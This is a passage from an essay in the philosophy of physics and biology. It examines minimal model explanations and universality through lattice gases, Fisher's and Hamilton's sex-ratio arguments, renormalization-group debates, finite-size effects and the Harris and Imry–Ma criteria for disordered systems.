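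A hexagonal grid also has preferred directions, but it does better than a square one because they cancel out of the sums that determine the flow. The equations of flow depend on the arrows through products of four cosines. For any direction in the plane, we can take the cosine of the angle between it and each permitted arrow, and add up the fourth powers. With four arrows at right angles, the total is 2 along an arrow and 1 halfway between two of them. With the hexagonal grid's six arrows, it is 2.25 in every direction.

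The gas should also have no conserved quantities that real fluids lack. If only head-on pairs collided, the number of particles heading east minus the number heading west would never change, and the same would be true along the grid's other two axes. That makes three conserved quantities, but momentum in a plane has only two components, so one is extra. Boghosian and Taylor (1994), in *Correlations and Renormalization in Lattice Gases*, note that three-particle collisions are essential because they remove it. When three particles meet at 120° to one another, Kadanoff's rule sends each back the way one of them came, which changes the east–west difference without changing the momentum. Some unwanted conserved quantities remain because particles can only hop between neighbouring points. A gas that starts with enough of them produces flows that the Navier–Stokes equations do not allow.

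So the models that failed, as well as the one that worked, support the claim that these features are necessary, at least when one states them carefully.

The role of the renormalization group is less direct. Batterman and Rice illustrate the procedure with Kadanoff's blocks of spins, but Boghosian and Taylor describe a different method that is usually used to derive the equations of the lattice gas. Physicists assume that particles about to collide are uncorrelated, then expand the equations in a small ratio, the distance a particle travels between collisions divided by the size of the flow. As this ratio shrinks, only equations for the conserved quantities remain, and the collisions affect only coefficients such as viscosity. Boghosian and Taylor drop the assumption about correlations and prove that, for a wide class of lattice gases, this only corrects the coefficients. They regard the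 result as the nonequilibrium equivalent of the universality classes found with the renormalization group. The parallel seems close enough for Batterman and Rice's purpose, since both methods show that microscopic differences matter less at larger scales.

The resemblance is also imperfect. *Cellular automaton fluids 1*, from the same period, derives "slightly modified" Navier–Stokes equations. One modification affects the term for the momentum that the fluid carries with it as it moves. This term is zero in a straight, steady channel flow, so the profile is still a parabola, but the lattice gas matches water less closely in flows that bend and swirl.

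### Fisher's sex ratio

Goldenfeld and Kadanoff warn that large-scale behaviour in biology and economics might depend on fine detail. Batterman and Rice nevertheless take their second example from biology. Many species produce about as many males as females, although they differ in how they mate, how long they live and how many young they have. In 1930 the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher gave an argument that applies to all of them.

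Suppose males are rarer than females. A newborn male will then have more offspring on average than a newborn female, so parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will on average have more grandchildren than others. The tendency spreads and males become more common, until the advantage is gone. The same happens in reverse if females are rarer.

The argument works because every child has exactly one father and one mother. Taken together, the sons of a generation therefore have as many children as the daughters do. Call this number G, and suppose there are N_M sons and N_F daughters, which cost their parents C_M and C_F each in food and effort. A unit of resources spent on sons brings G/(N_M C_M) grandchildren on average, and a unit spent on daughters brings G/(N_F C_F). If one is larger, parents do better by shifting resources towards that sex. The population settles when the two are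 equal, which requires N_M C_M = N_F C_F. Parents as a whole then spend the same total on each sex, and the male share of offspring is

C_F/(C_M + C_F)

If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, the male share is one half. Suppose instead that a son takes 3 units and a daughter takes 2. The male share is then 2/5. In a generation of 100, the 40 sons take 120 units in total, and so do the 60 daughters. If they have 240 children, each son averages 6 and each daughter 4, which is 2 children per unit either way.

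Povich, citing Batterman and Rice, puts C_M in the numerator of the ratio and defines it as the average cost of one male, so the ratio gives the share of daughters. If it were the share of sons, the example would have 60 sons and 40 daughters, and parents would be investing 180 units in sons and 80 in daughters for the same number of grandchildren. That could not last, because any parent who switched to daughters would get more grandchildren from the same investment. Reading C_M and C_F as the total investment in each sex doesn't help either, because the two totals are equal and the ratio would always be one half. The error makes no difference when the average costs are equal, which is the case that Batterman and Rice want to explain.

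Many details are indeed irrelevant to Fisher's argument. Among elephant seals, a few large males father most of the pups. If 100 males and 100 females produce 200 pups, the males average two each, whether every male fathers two or ten of them father twenty each. Having a son is riskier than having a daughter, but the average number of grandchildren is the same.

Batterman and Rice treat this as a second minimal model explanation. The shared pattern is the even sex ratio, the systems are populations of different species, and their common feature is what Batterman and Rice call a linear substitution cost. Povich takes this to mean that a son requires the same resources as a daughter. Taken literally, the phrase means only that parents can trade sons for daughters at a constant rate. A constant rate of three daughters for two sons, for example, leads to equal investment in each sex but not to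 equal numbers.

### Wasps that compete with their brothers

The sex ratio can be uneven even when sons and daughters take equal resources to raise. In 1967 William Hamilton described species in which a few females lay their eggs together in one patch, such as a fruit or the body of another insect. The young mate there, and only the mated daughters fly off to found new patches. Brothers therefore compete with one another for mates, so a mother who produces more sons is partly adding rivals for the sons she already has.

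Suppose two mothers share a patch and lay 20 eggs each, half of them male. Each mother's 10 sons are half the males, so they mate with 10 of the 20 females. She passes on her genes through 10 daughters and 10 matings, a total of 20. If one mother switches to 5 sons and 15 daughters, her sons are only a third of the males, but there are now 25 females to mate with. She gets 15 daughters and about 8.3 matings, a total of 23.3, so Fisher's even ratio is unstable here.

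To find the ratio that is stable, let n mothers share a patch and let all but one of them produce a fraction x* of sons. If the remaining mother produces a fraction x, her success per egg is

W = (1 − x) + [x/(x + (n − 1)x*)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − x*)]

The first term counts her daughters. The second multiplies her sons' share of the males by the number of females in the patch. At equilibrium she cannot gain by moving slightly away from what the others do. Setting the rate of change of W to zero at x = x* gives Hamilton's result:

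x* = (n − 1)/2n

With two mothers, the male share is 0.25. With three it is 0.33, and with ten it is 0.45. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. (The unusual genetics of wasps lowers these figures a little.)

Sons and daughters take the same resources to raise throughout this calculation, so equal resources are not enough to put a population in the class with even sex ratios. Its members also have to mate across the whole population, or at least in groups with many founders. Batterman and Rice could add this condition to their list, just as physicists had to learn which grids behave like fluids. But getting the boundary of the class right matters, because a biologist who knew only about the resources would predict an even ratio for these wasps and be wrong by a factor of two.

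### Whether the biological case involves coarse-graining

Fisher averages only once, over the whole population, whereas the renormalization group averages repeatedly. Povich says in a footnote that biologists must be using some other mathematical method, and that Batterman and Rice don't say which one.

Fisher's equilibrium differs from the missing fixed point, although both draw in systems that start from different places. Natural selection changes the population itself over many generations. When a physicist coarse-grains a magnet by grouping its spins into blocks, only the description changes and the magnet stays the same.

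Hamilton's formula comes closer to what is needed. The male share falls short of one half by 1/(2n), so doubling the number of founders halves the shortfall. The shortfall shrinks as an irrelevant detail would when the scale doubles, but doubling n requires putting twice as many mothers in each patch, which changes who competes with whom. If two patches are merely counted as one, the same brothers still compete in the same places, and with two founders in each original patch the male share stays at 0.25.

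The biological example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the lattice gas does. Fisher's argument shows that many differences between species are irrelevant because they leave the average return on a son unchanged. But it does not establish a universality class in the technical sense, because there is no transformation to define one.

### How Batterman and Rice developed the view

In 2021 Batterman and Rice each published a book that took the account further. In *A Middle Way*, which stays close to physics and engineering, Batterman argues that the best place to connect a material's atoms with its everyday behaviour is at the scales in between, where one finds grains, cracks and layers. Take a block made of equal amounts of a stiff material and one a hundredth as stiff. If the materials form layers, the block is about half as stiff as the stiff material when pulled along the layers,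 but only about a fiftieth as stiff when pulled across them. No one could predict this difference from the materials' chemistry and proportions alone, but an engineer who knows how the layers lie can work out the stiffness to use in Euler's buckling formula without considering the atoms.

Rice's *Leveraging Distortions* works towards a general theory of how inaccurate models explain. It argues against the assumption that a model can be divided into accurate parts that do the explaining and false parts that are harmless. In an earlier paper, *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice argued that many models distort their targets as a whole, and that scientists accept this because the distortion lets them use mathematical techniques they could not otherwise apply. Universality then provides a link between the model and the world that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

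One of his examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, which predicts the proportions of different gene combinations in a population that is infinitely large and free of natural selection. Biologists use the resulting equilibrium in their explanations, but it no longer holds without those false assumptions.

Rice (2022), replying to critics of his book *Leveraging Distortions*, revises the original argument. He says that only an explanation of universality itself has to show *why* details are irrelevant. Other explanations need only show *that* they are irrelevant. An economist, for example, can explain why a monopoly charges more than a competitive firm without explaining why this holds whatever consumers earn. Fewer explanations therefore need an account of why details are irrelevant than a reader of the 2014 paper might have supposed.

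The other change is to the idea of a universality class. One critic asked whether two models of lifetime income belong to the same class if one uses only a person's years of education and the other also uses their parents' education. Rice answers that this depends on which pattern one wants to explain, and on whether the parents' education makes a difference to it. This makes the idea much easier to apply outside physics, where there is often no transformation to calculate with, but also easier to misuse. If two systems belong to the same class whenever they share a pattern for similar reasons, then putting a model and its target in one class is not evidence that the model's other details are harmless. Someone still has to show that separately, as physicists did for the lattice gas.

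## Disputes over what does the explaining

In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, the philosopher Marc Lange (2015) objects that Batterman and Rice's account lets explanation run in both directions, that it is a common features account after all, and that it requires explanations to explain too much. Travis McKenna defends Batterman and Rice against all three objections in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*.

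### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

If the lattice gas, a toy model of a fluid, explains how water flows because the two belong to the same universality class, then the flow of water should also explain how the lattice gas behaves. But Lange points out that scientists never explain a simplified model by appeal to a complicated real system.

McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain a pattern, the parabolic flow found in water, gasoline and arrows on a grid. The explanation is the argument that identifies the class of systems that share this pattern, and the lattice gas and the water are both members of that class. Neither explains the other, so there is no asymmetry to account for.

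This answers the objection for the pattern, though it gives the model a smaller role than the phrase "minimal model explanation" suggests. But McKenna also allows that someone who has explained the pattern can use the result to explain a particular fluid, and Lange's question applies again there. Anyone who knows that xenon is in the Ising class can infer from its measured β that the three-dimensional Ising model has nearly the same exponent. The measurement is evidence about the model, but it doesn't explain why the model has that exponent. Shared membership in a universality class allows inference in both directions but not explanation in both, so explanation must require something more.

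Lange also argues that flowing to the same fixed point is itself a feature that all members of a class share. If that feature explains their shared behaviour, Batterman and Rice are offering a common features account themselves. McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice separate the question of how accurate a model has to be from the question of what makes it explanatory. Flowing to the same fixed point might help with the second question, but a modeller can't use it to decide what to get right. Someone building a lattice gas, for example, needs to know that collisions must conserve momentum, and advice to make the gas flow to the same fixed point as water wouldn't help.

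This shows that Batterman and Rice's account differs from the ones they criticise. But saying that two systems flow to the same fixed point explains little by itself, because it nearly repeats that they look alike at large scales. The totals of the two bets approach the same bell curve because both bets have a finite variance, and because adding and rescaling shrinks every higher cumulant by a known factor. Lange can point to the finite variance, which is a common feature, and Batterman and Rice can point to the shrinking, which is a mathematical result. The remaining disagreement is over whether the mathematics is part of the explanation or only a reason to believe it.

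Batterman and Rice say that citing locality, conservation and symmetry is not enough until someone explains why fluids share them and why nothing else matters. Lange's remaining objection is that there is no reason to demand this, since an explanation can rest on a symmetry without explaining the symmetry. McKenna replies that without those further explanations, nobody could tell whether the likeness between the lattice gas and water was more than a coincidence, or how far to trust it.

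McKenna is right about the irrelevant details. An engineer who relies on the lattice gas has to know that its odd collision rule doesn't change the shape of the flow, but she doesn't have to know why momentum is conserved in water. (Physicists explain conservation by the fact that the laws of motion are the same everywhere in space, but they didn't get that explanation from the renormalization group.) Even for the irrelevant details, the reply shows only that she needs an answer before she can trust the model. Lange could agree and still deny that the answer is part of the explanation, just as a witness's honesty is a reason to believe her story but not part of it.

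### Showing that details are irrelevant and showing why

Povich doubts that the renormalization group can answer Batterman and Rice's questions. In his view, it shows that details are irrelevant without showing why. He illustrates the difference with the cerebellum, which contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to play no part in consciousness. Someone can know this without knowing why. Povich admits that the distinction is unclear for the lattice gas.

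How far a calculation explains why the details don't matter depends on how the physicist did it. The rule for cumulants gives a reason, because it shows how the rescaling outweighs the adding for every cumulant above the second. If a physicist instead simulated two models, coarse-grained both and found that the results agreed, this would show only that the models' differences don't matter. Povich's objection is therefore weak against the exact calculations and much stronger against simulations, which are often all that is feasible for complicated components.

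He has a better case on why fluids share their features. Liquid crystals, the fluids used in flat screens, often have rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up, so the fluid has a preferred direction. The ordinary Navier–Stokes equations fail for them, and physicists have to add terms for the alignment. Physicists have to study each fluid's molecules to learn that water lacks such a direction and a liquid crystal has one. The renormalization group does not reveal this, since physicists put the symmetry in at the start of the calculation and learn what follows from it.

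Povich then argues that the questions don't need answers. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. Nobody calls this explanation incomplete for not saying why all three are round, and there is probably no single reason. If explanations could rely only on facts that need no explanation, hardly any would count as explanations, and Batterman and Rice would have to say why their own questions can stop where they do.

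The regress argument succeeds against a general demand that explainers explain their premises. The tomato example is less persuasive about irrelevance, because a tomato's colour obviously has no effect on how it rolls, whereas nobody could see in advance that the shape of a carbon dioxide molecule has no effect on β. Franklin (2018) argues more generally, in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, that an explanation can leave irrelevance unstated when it is obvious, but that demonstrating it is an important part of the explanation when it isn't.

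Povich proposes that a model explains by showing what the phenomenon depends on. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he holds that a good explanation lets someone answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, the lattice gas explains because it accurately represents locality, conservation and symmetry, and because a fluid without one of them would flow differently. The renormalization group is then a tool for discovering these features.

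The proposal also handles the xenon case. Povich discusses an old example in which the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun determine the length of the shadow. One can calculate the height from the shadow, but the height doesn't depend on the shadow, so the shadow doesn't explain it. Xenon and the Ising model are more like two shadows cast by the same pole. The exponent of each depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, and neither exponent depends on the other.

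Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, add a historical reason to think about dependence. Before the renormalization group, physicists already had Landau's theory, which gives very different systems the same exponents, with β = 1/2 in any number of dimensions. It predicts too much universality, and experiments contradicted it. Physicists still had to explain why exponents are the same across so many materials yet differ between a sheet and a block, or between magnets with different symmetries. An account that mentions only irrelevant details doesn't explain these differences. Batterman and Rice can accommodate the point, since they speak of finding the boundaries of a class, but those boundaries lie where a difference between systems starts to matter.

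### Causes and mathematics

Reutlinger argued in 2014 that renormalization group explanations are not causal. He held that their explanatory power comes from mathematical operations, the transformations and the flow towards a fixed point, which correspond to nothing in a magnet. No physical process in the magnet groups its spins into blocks, for example. Povich objected that the explanation lies in what these operations uncover, not in the operations themselves. Similarly, roundness explains why bowling balls roll, whatever method showed that only roundness matters to rolling.

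By 2017, Reutlinger and Saatsi had adopted a view much closer to Povich's, on which mathematics explains by showing what the exponents depend on, though they still call the explanation non-causal. They compare it to adding forces. Two ropes that pull a cart in the same direction with forces of 3 and 1 units have the same effect as two that each pull with a force of 2. Given the rule for adding forces, this follows by arithmetic. Similarly, given the laws of statistical physics and a coarse-graining transformation, it follows mathematically that two magnets belong to the same class.

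In *Universality Caused* (2019), Emily Sullivan argues against the reasons philosophers have given for calling these explanations non-causal.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a cause. Woodward's test, as Povich describes it, is roughly that one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first, and nothing else that matters, would change the second. The change need not be feasible. No one can double the size of the moon's orbit, but we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides, so the moon's position counts as a cause of them. Povich thinks the resources needed to raise sons are plausibly a cause of the sex ratio by this test, since a drug that made males need more resources would shift the ratio over generations. He finds it hard to say the same of conservation laws, because there is no ordinary physical way to switch them off. He also does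 not think the shape of a liquid crystal's molecules causes the behaviour of the whole fluid, because the molecules are parts of the fluid.

Experimenters can change the number of dimensions, although it seems an even less likely cause. Saatsi and Reutlinger note that a solid magnet made of flat layers counts as two-dimensional if spins in different layers do not interact. Strengthening the links between layers turns it into a three-dimensional magnet, and near the critical point β rises from 1/8 to about 0.33. That looks like causing a change in β, which favours Sullivan. But the reason three dimensions give 0.33 is mathematical, and would be the same whatever forces held the layers together. Explanations that use Euler's formula also combine causes and mathematics. Shortening a strut causes it to bear more weight, and mathematics explains how much more. Engineers use the formula without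 deciding whether the explanation is causal or mathematical, and little in the rest of the argument about universality depends on which it is called.

### Whether the explanation needs infinite systems

A more consequential dispute concerns the role of infinity. A magnet with finitely many spins has no phase transition in the strict sense. Its free energy is the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials that each vary smoothly with temperature, so it has no kink or jump. The critical fixed point also has an infinite correlation length. In a finite magnet, correlations can't extend further than the magnet, and each round of coarse-graining shortens them relative to the blocks. A finite magnet can therefore pass near the critical fixed point but never settle there.

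Batterman accepts that atomic theory is right about what magnets and fluids are made of, but concludes that it can't explain their shared behaviour. In his view, the explanation makes an "ineliminable appeal" to infinite systems, so it can't be a derivation from facts about the finite number of atoms in a real magnet. Margaret Morrison goes further and treats the renormalization group as a source of physical information in its own right. She says that what happens in finite systems is in many ways irrelevant to it.

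John Norton's distinction between approximations and idealizations helps here. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization is a different, fictional system that someone studies in its place. Wu (2021), in *Explaining Universality*, uses two of his examples to show why the difference matters. Take a ball of radius 1, cut it in half and insert a cylinder of length a between the halves. The ratio of surface to volume is

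(4π + 2πa)/(4π/3 + πa)

which starts at 3 and approaches 2 as the capsule gets longer. An infinitely long cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so it makes no difference whether one thinks about the infinite object or about very long capsules. Now stretch the ball into a longer and longer ellipsoid instead. The ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But at any fixed distance from the middle, the surface gets ever closer to the same infinite cylinder, which has a ratio of 2. Anyone who studied the infinite object to learn about long ellipsoids would get the wrong answer.

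Norton regards fixed points as approximations, mere "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties". Saatsi and Reutlinger agree, but they think he has to show how such a peg can be indispensable to an explanation. They do this using their view of dependence, on which the exponents depend on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the forces, all of which finite magnets have. Nobody who explains universality asks what β would have been if the fixed point had been different while everything else stayed the same. Physicists need the fixed point to do the calculation and to state what the members of a class share, but that is no reason to think it represents anything in the magnet.

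This answers Morrison well, since her conclusion is about what exists. It answers Batterman less completely, since he asks what the theory of atoms can explain, and Saatsi and Reutlinger leave that question partly open. They suspect that the kind of irreducibility he means is very common. For example, nobody in eighteenth-century Königsberg could walk through the city crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once, because too many parts of the city had an odd number of bridges. That explanation doesn't mention the atoms in the bridges either, and few people would conclude from it that physics is limited.

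Wu tries to do without infinite systems altogether. Batterman's case depends on systems flowing all the way to the critical fixed point, which only infinite systems do. Wu calls this the convergence property. Wu defines another property that large finite systems can have, based on the linear approximation that physicists use close to the fixed point. Wu proves that, under certain conditions, the two properties sort systems into the same universality classes. The exponents also come from the linear approximation, so finite systems supply those as well.

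A rough calculation with the exponents of the square grid shows why this is plausible. Suppose a magnet several thousand spins wide is 0.1% away from its critical temperature and also differs from the fixed point in some irrelevant respect. Each doubling of the block size doubles the distance from the critical temperature and divides the irrelevant difference by four. After five doublings, the magnet is only about 3% from criticality, while the irrelevant difference has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size. The magnet is now close enough to the fixed point for the fixed point's growth factors to apply. After another five doublings it is far away again, but by then the physicist has enough information to find the exponents.

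Essentialists, as Wu calls those on Batterman's side, can still say that finding the fixed point requires thinking about infinite systems. Craig Callender and Tarun Menon accept this but see no threat in it, because the theory of atoms can describe infinitely many atoms as well as a few, and considering an infinite system is different from pretending that a particular magnet is infinite. Together, these replies make a strong case that real universality doesn't depend on real infinities. However, they apply only to large systems, and Wu's result holds only under certain conditions.

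### Blocks of spins and fields

Batterman and Rice use the block-spin version of the renormalization group as their illustration. Franklin, building on work by Paul Mainwood, argues that this version does not explain universality, although another version does.

He begins with a traveller who notices that, in every house she visits in a foreign country, the youngest child sleeps with its head lower than its feet. One family says this will make the child taller, another that blood flowing to the head will make the child cleverer, and a third that it keeps the head cool. Even if she believes them all, she still doesn't know why every family does it. A physicist who calculates β separately for each model is in a similar position. Explaining the shared value requires finding something the systems have in common and showing that it is enough to produce the same β.

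Block spins fall short of this, according to Franklin, because the calculation begins with a model of a magnet. Kadanoff could show that the relative strength of couplings to near and more distant neighbours doesn't affect the magnet's exponents, but this doesn't show that a fluid, which has no grid and no spins, has the same exponents. Physicists also usually discard some of the new couplings that coarse-graining produces, so that the model keeps its original form. The result therefore still depends on the model they started with.

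Lee and Yang connected magnets with fluids by translating the Ising model into a fluid of cells that are either full or empty. Franklin replies that the renormalization group played no part in the translation, and that molecules can move in many more ways than the two states available to a cell.

The version he accepts, the field-theoretic method, starts from the order parameter instead. The field φ(x) is the order parameter's average over a region around the point x that contains many components but is much smaller than the correlation length. For a magnet, φ is the local magnetization, and for a fluid it is a difference in density. The physicist writes the energy as a sum of terms: one for how sharply φ changes across space, one proportional to φ² and one proportional to φ⁴. Odd powers drop out if positive and negative values of φ are equivalent. Coarse-graining then means averaging over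 the smallest-scale remaining fluctuations, step by step.

Particular materials will have further terms, such as φ⁶ and φ⁸, in amounts that nobody knows. But a simple count shows which of them matter. In d dimensions, the term φ^p is relevant if

p − d(p − 2)/2

is positive, and irrelevant if it is negative. In three dimensions this comes to 2 for φ² and 1 for φ⁴, the terms that every system in the class shares. It is 0 for φ⁶, which closer calculation places among the irrelevant terms, and −1 for φ⁸. Every higher power does worse. The count doesn't mention magnets or fluids, so it covers any three-dimensional system with an order parameter of this kind.

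Franklin admits that nobody knows how to write down the extra terms for xenon or for a particular magnet, so the familiar diagrams in which different substances flow to one point do not show the paths of actual substances. He takes some comfort from magnets that slightly prefer one axis, where physicists have matched a term in the energy to a physical detail and correctly predicted a change of class. That term is relevant, however, so the evidence for the irrelevant terms is indirect. The count is also limited in two dimensions, where it gives 2 for every power of φ and so cannot separate the terms that matter for a magnetic film from those that don't.

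Even so, his distinction sets a useful standard. If a researcher varied the traders' rules in a model of a market and prices behaved the same way throughout, that would show that some details are irrelevant to how prices behave in that model. To show that a market with different institutions belongs to the same class, the researcher would need either a general argument like the count of powers or a separate study of that market.

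### Reducing an explanation and keeping it

Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, argues that the field-theoretic method is not irreducible in Batterman's sense, even though it describes a fluid through averages over many molecules. On his account, an explanation is reducible if facts about the parts are enough to derive each dependency it mentions and to justify whatever it leaves out. He still thinks physicists should keep the higher-level explanation, because it is simpler and applies more widely than any account in terms of molecules.

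The assumption that a system at its critical point looks the same at every scale needs justifying. Power laws have this property. If a quantity grows as the square root of distance, it doubles between 5 and 20 metres and again between 50 and 200. An exponential, by contrast, has a built-in scale. If it grows 4.5-fold between half a metre and 2 metres, it grows more than three-million-fold between 5 and 20.

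Franklin explains the lack of scale in a fluid by considering what limits the size of a bubble. Below the critical temperature, molecules need extra energy to leave the liquid for the vapour. At the critical point this extra energy falls to zero and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress, so nothing stops a bubble from growing. Bubbles of every size appear and scatter light, which turns a clear fluid milky. Similarly, in a magnet at low temperatures, a large patch of reversed spins takes too much energy to last, but at the critical temperature patches can grow as large as the magnet. Real systems are scale-free only over a limited range, from a little above the size of a molecule up to the size of the container, and Franklin thinks this limited range is all the renormalization group needs.

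He accuses Saatsi and Reutlinger of overlooking this dependency. Their list should include the fact that a system without approximate scale invariance would not show the critical behaviour of any class.

Franklin calls his argument heuristic, and one weakness is that it explains the bubbles partly by the fluid's enormous compressibility. Physicists use the renormalization group to explain, among other things, why compressibility grows near the critical point. A full reduction would have to start from the forces between molecules, and nobody has worked one out in detail for real fluids. Franklin does establish when the explanation stops being reliable. Details are irrelevant while large fluctuations dominate, but as a fluid moves away from its critical point and the bubbles die down, xenon and carbon dioxide begin to behave differently again.

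### Tens or thousands of components

If an infinite system is only an approximation to a real one, its accuracy depends on the number of components. A sheet of Ising spins gives a rough idea of how. Its transition is smeared out over the range of temperatures in which the correlation length would exceed the sheet's width. In two dimensions ν = 1, so for a sheet L spins wide that range is about 1/L of the critical temperature. By the time renormalization has reduced the whole sheet to a single block, the irrelevant difference that shrinks most slowly has fallen by a factor of L².

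| Spins in the sheet | Width | Doublings until one block is left | Smearing of the transition | Irrelevant difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6 | 2.6 | 17% | 1/36 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 5 | 3% | 1/1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% | about a millionth |

With 36 spins, there is almost no range close enough to the critical point for its exponents to apply but far enough away that the edges don't interfere, so a measurement of β would probably be meaningless. The order is also less stable, because a small sheet with most of its spins up can flip to mostly down by chance and stay that way for a while, which practically never happens in a large magnet. A thousand spins are enough to tell the regimes apart and locate the transition to within a few per cent, but two universality classes with similar exponents would still be hard to distinguish.

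Other systems lose their details more slowly. The skewness of a total of independent bets shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so a total of 32 bets still has 18% of the skewness of a single bet. Someone watching totals of 32 could find out fairly soon whether the individual bets were lopsided. The collective behaviour of a few dozen programs might therefore reflect the peculiarities of individual programs, even if that of a million would not.

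Researchers can also use small systems to find a critical exponent, without needing an infinite magnet. At the critical temperature, the width L of a finite magnet takes the place of the correlation length, so the susceptibility grows as L^(7/4) on a square grid. A sheet 32 spins wide is about 3.4 times as sensitive to a field as one 16 wide, and comparing several widths gives the exponent. A system in which every component responds to all the others has no width, but researchers can vary the number of components instead. Runs with 50, 100, 200 and 400 programs would test a supposed universality class better than a single run with 750.

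## When differences between components drop out

Every spin in the Ising model has the same coupling and the same field. But in a population of programs from different firms, one program may respond strongly to the others' choices, another may respond weakly, and a third may favour one option from the start. The averaging described so far removes differences between systems. Whether it also removes differences between the components of a single system is a separate question, which physicists have studied for half a century because real crystals contain impurities.

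Physicists call a difference between components *quenched* if it stays fixed while they observe the system, like a foreign atom stuck in a crystal, and *annealed* if it fluctuates during that time. According to *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (2013), annealed differences are easier to handle. If they are in equilibrium with the rest of the system, a physicist can treat them as additional fluctuating parts of it. Differences between programs that nobody edits during a run are quenched, and their effect depends on whether the programs differ in coupling or in bias.

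### Unequal couplings

Suppose the couplings in a magnet vary slightly and randomly from place to place. A region with stronger couplings than average then has a slightly higher local critical temperature. In 1974 the physicist A. Brooks Harris worked out when these variations matter.

Near the transition, spins act together in regions about as wide as the correlation length ξ. Such a region contains about ξ^d spins, so its average coupling differs from that of other regions by an amount proportional to ξ^(−d/2). The magnet's distance from its critical temperature is proportional to ξ^(−1/ν). Both quantities shrink as the magnet approaches the transition, and the differences between regions shrink faster if d/2 is greater than 1/ν, that is, if

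dν > 2

This is the *Harris criterion*. When it holds, weak differences in coupling don't change the critical exponents. Otherwise, some regions are above their own critical temperature while others are below theirs, and the exponents have to change. Physicists often state the criterion as α < 0, where α = 2 − dν is the exponent for heat capacity.

For the three-dimensional Ising model, ν is 0.630 and dν is 1.89, so the criterion fails. It holds for the Heisenberg model, in which spins can point anywhere in space. *Critical exponents of the three dimensional diluted Ising model* notes that, of the standard models of magnetism in three dimensions, only the Ising model has a positive α. (Spins that turn in a plane pass narrowly. With the predicted ν of 0.669, dν is 2.007.)

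Gordillo-Guerrero and Ruiz-Lorenzo (2007), in *Self-Averaging in the Three Dimensional Site Diluted Heisenberg Model*, tested the case favourable to universality by simulating Heisenberg magnets with spins missing at random. Even with many spins missing, the critical exponents agreed well with those of the complete magnet.

In the Ising case, disorder changes the exponents, but different kinds of disorder give the same new values. In *Universality class of 3D site-diluted and bond-diluted Ising systems*, Hasenbusch, Parisen Toldin and colleagues simulated magnets with missing spins and magnets with missing links, at two concentrations each. They found strong evidence that both belong to a single class, with ν = 0.683 and β = 0.354. Experiments on crystals that mix magnetic and nonmagnetic atoms give ν = 0.69 and β = 0.350. *Universality in disordered systems* (2010) reports that magnets whose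 links are all present but vary in strength fall into the same class. The new value of dν is 2.05, so this class satisfies the criterion that the pure class fails.

The change in exponents is easy to miss. Relative to the distance from the critical temperature, the variation between regions grows as ξ^(1/ν − d/2), or about ξ^0.087, where ξ is the correlation length. This is only about 6% per doubling of ξ, so a faint variation would need nearly forty doublings to grow tenfold. *Bond dilution in the 3D Ising model* accordingly reports that the new exponents appear only in a small range around the critical point, and that the size of this range depends on the concentration of impurities.

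Some measurements would not reveal a change of universality class, whatever the system. Runs of different sizes at the critical point give exponent ratios such as β/ν, which is 0.518 in both the pure and the disordered class. Researchers who compared populations of 50, 100, 200 and 400 programs might therefore find the expected ratio even if the differences between the programs had changed the class.

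It is also possible to mistake one universality class for many. For years, simulations of diluted Ising magnets gave exponents that seemed to vary with the number of missing spins, as if every mixture were its own class. Hasenbusch and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant details whose effects shrink unusually slowly as the scale grows. In the disordered class, the scale must grow about eightfold to halve the slowest-shrinking effect, compared with about two and a half times in the pure class.

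On a square grid, dν is exactly 2, so the criterion is inconclusive. *Ising exponents in the two-dimensional site-diluted Ising model* concludes that the exponents stay the same as in the pure system, with corrections that shrink only logarithmically as the system grows. *Nonsingular increase in magnetic susceptibility and transition in universality* (2023) instead presents data suggesting that β varies once enough spins are missing.

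*Quantum Griffiths effects and smeared phase transitions in metals* (2010) stresses that the criterion is necessary but not sufficient for differences between components to drop out, because it only tracks how the average strength of those differences changes as the scale grows. A rare region with unusually strong couplings can sometimes dominate the behaviour of the whole system.

Programs that all observe one another have no dimension d, but a simple model covers them. Let m be the average state of the population, between −1 and 1, and suppose that component i responds to it with an average state of tanh(K_i m). Then m must equal the average of tanh(K_i m) over all components. For small m this becomes

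m = ⟨K⟩m − ⟨K³⟩m³/3

where the angle brackets denote averages over the population. The solution with m different from zero is

m² = 3(⟨K⟩ − 1)/⟨K³⟩

Order therefore appears when the average coupling passes 1, and it grows as the square root of the excess. This makes β equal to 1/2 however much the couplings vary, provided ⟨K³⟩ is positive, which a large number of contrarians could prevent. If half the components have a coupling of 0.5 and half 1.5, the transition comes at the same average coupling as when all have 1, but just beyond it m is about a quarter smaller.

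### Unequal biases

Now suppose the couplings are equal but each spin has its own small field, pointing up or down at random, and the fields average to zero over the magnet. In 1975 Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma asked whether such a magnet could still become ordered.

In a d-dimensional magnet with every spin up, turning over a block L spins wide creates a boundary of mismatched neighbours. This raises the energy by an amount of order JL^(d−1), where J is the strength of the interaction. The block also contains L^d random fields. If their typical size is σ, their sum is of order σL^(d/2), and in about half of all blocks it favours down. Turning over one of those blocks lowers the field energy by an amount of that order. The magnet stays ordered only if the boundary energy grows faster with L than this reduction, so d − 1 must exceed d/2, which means d must exceed 2.

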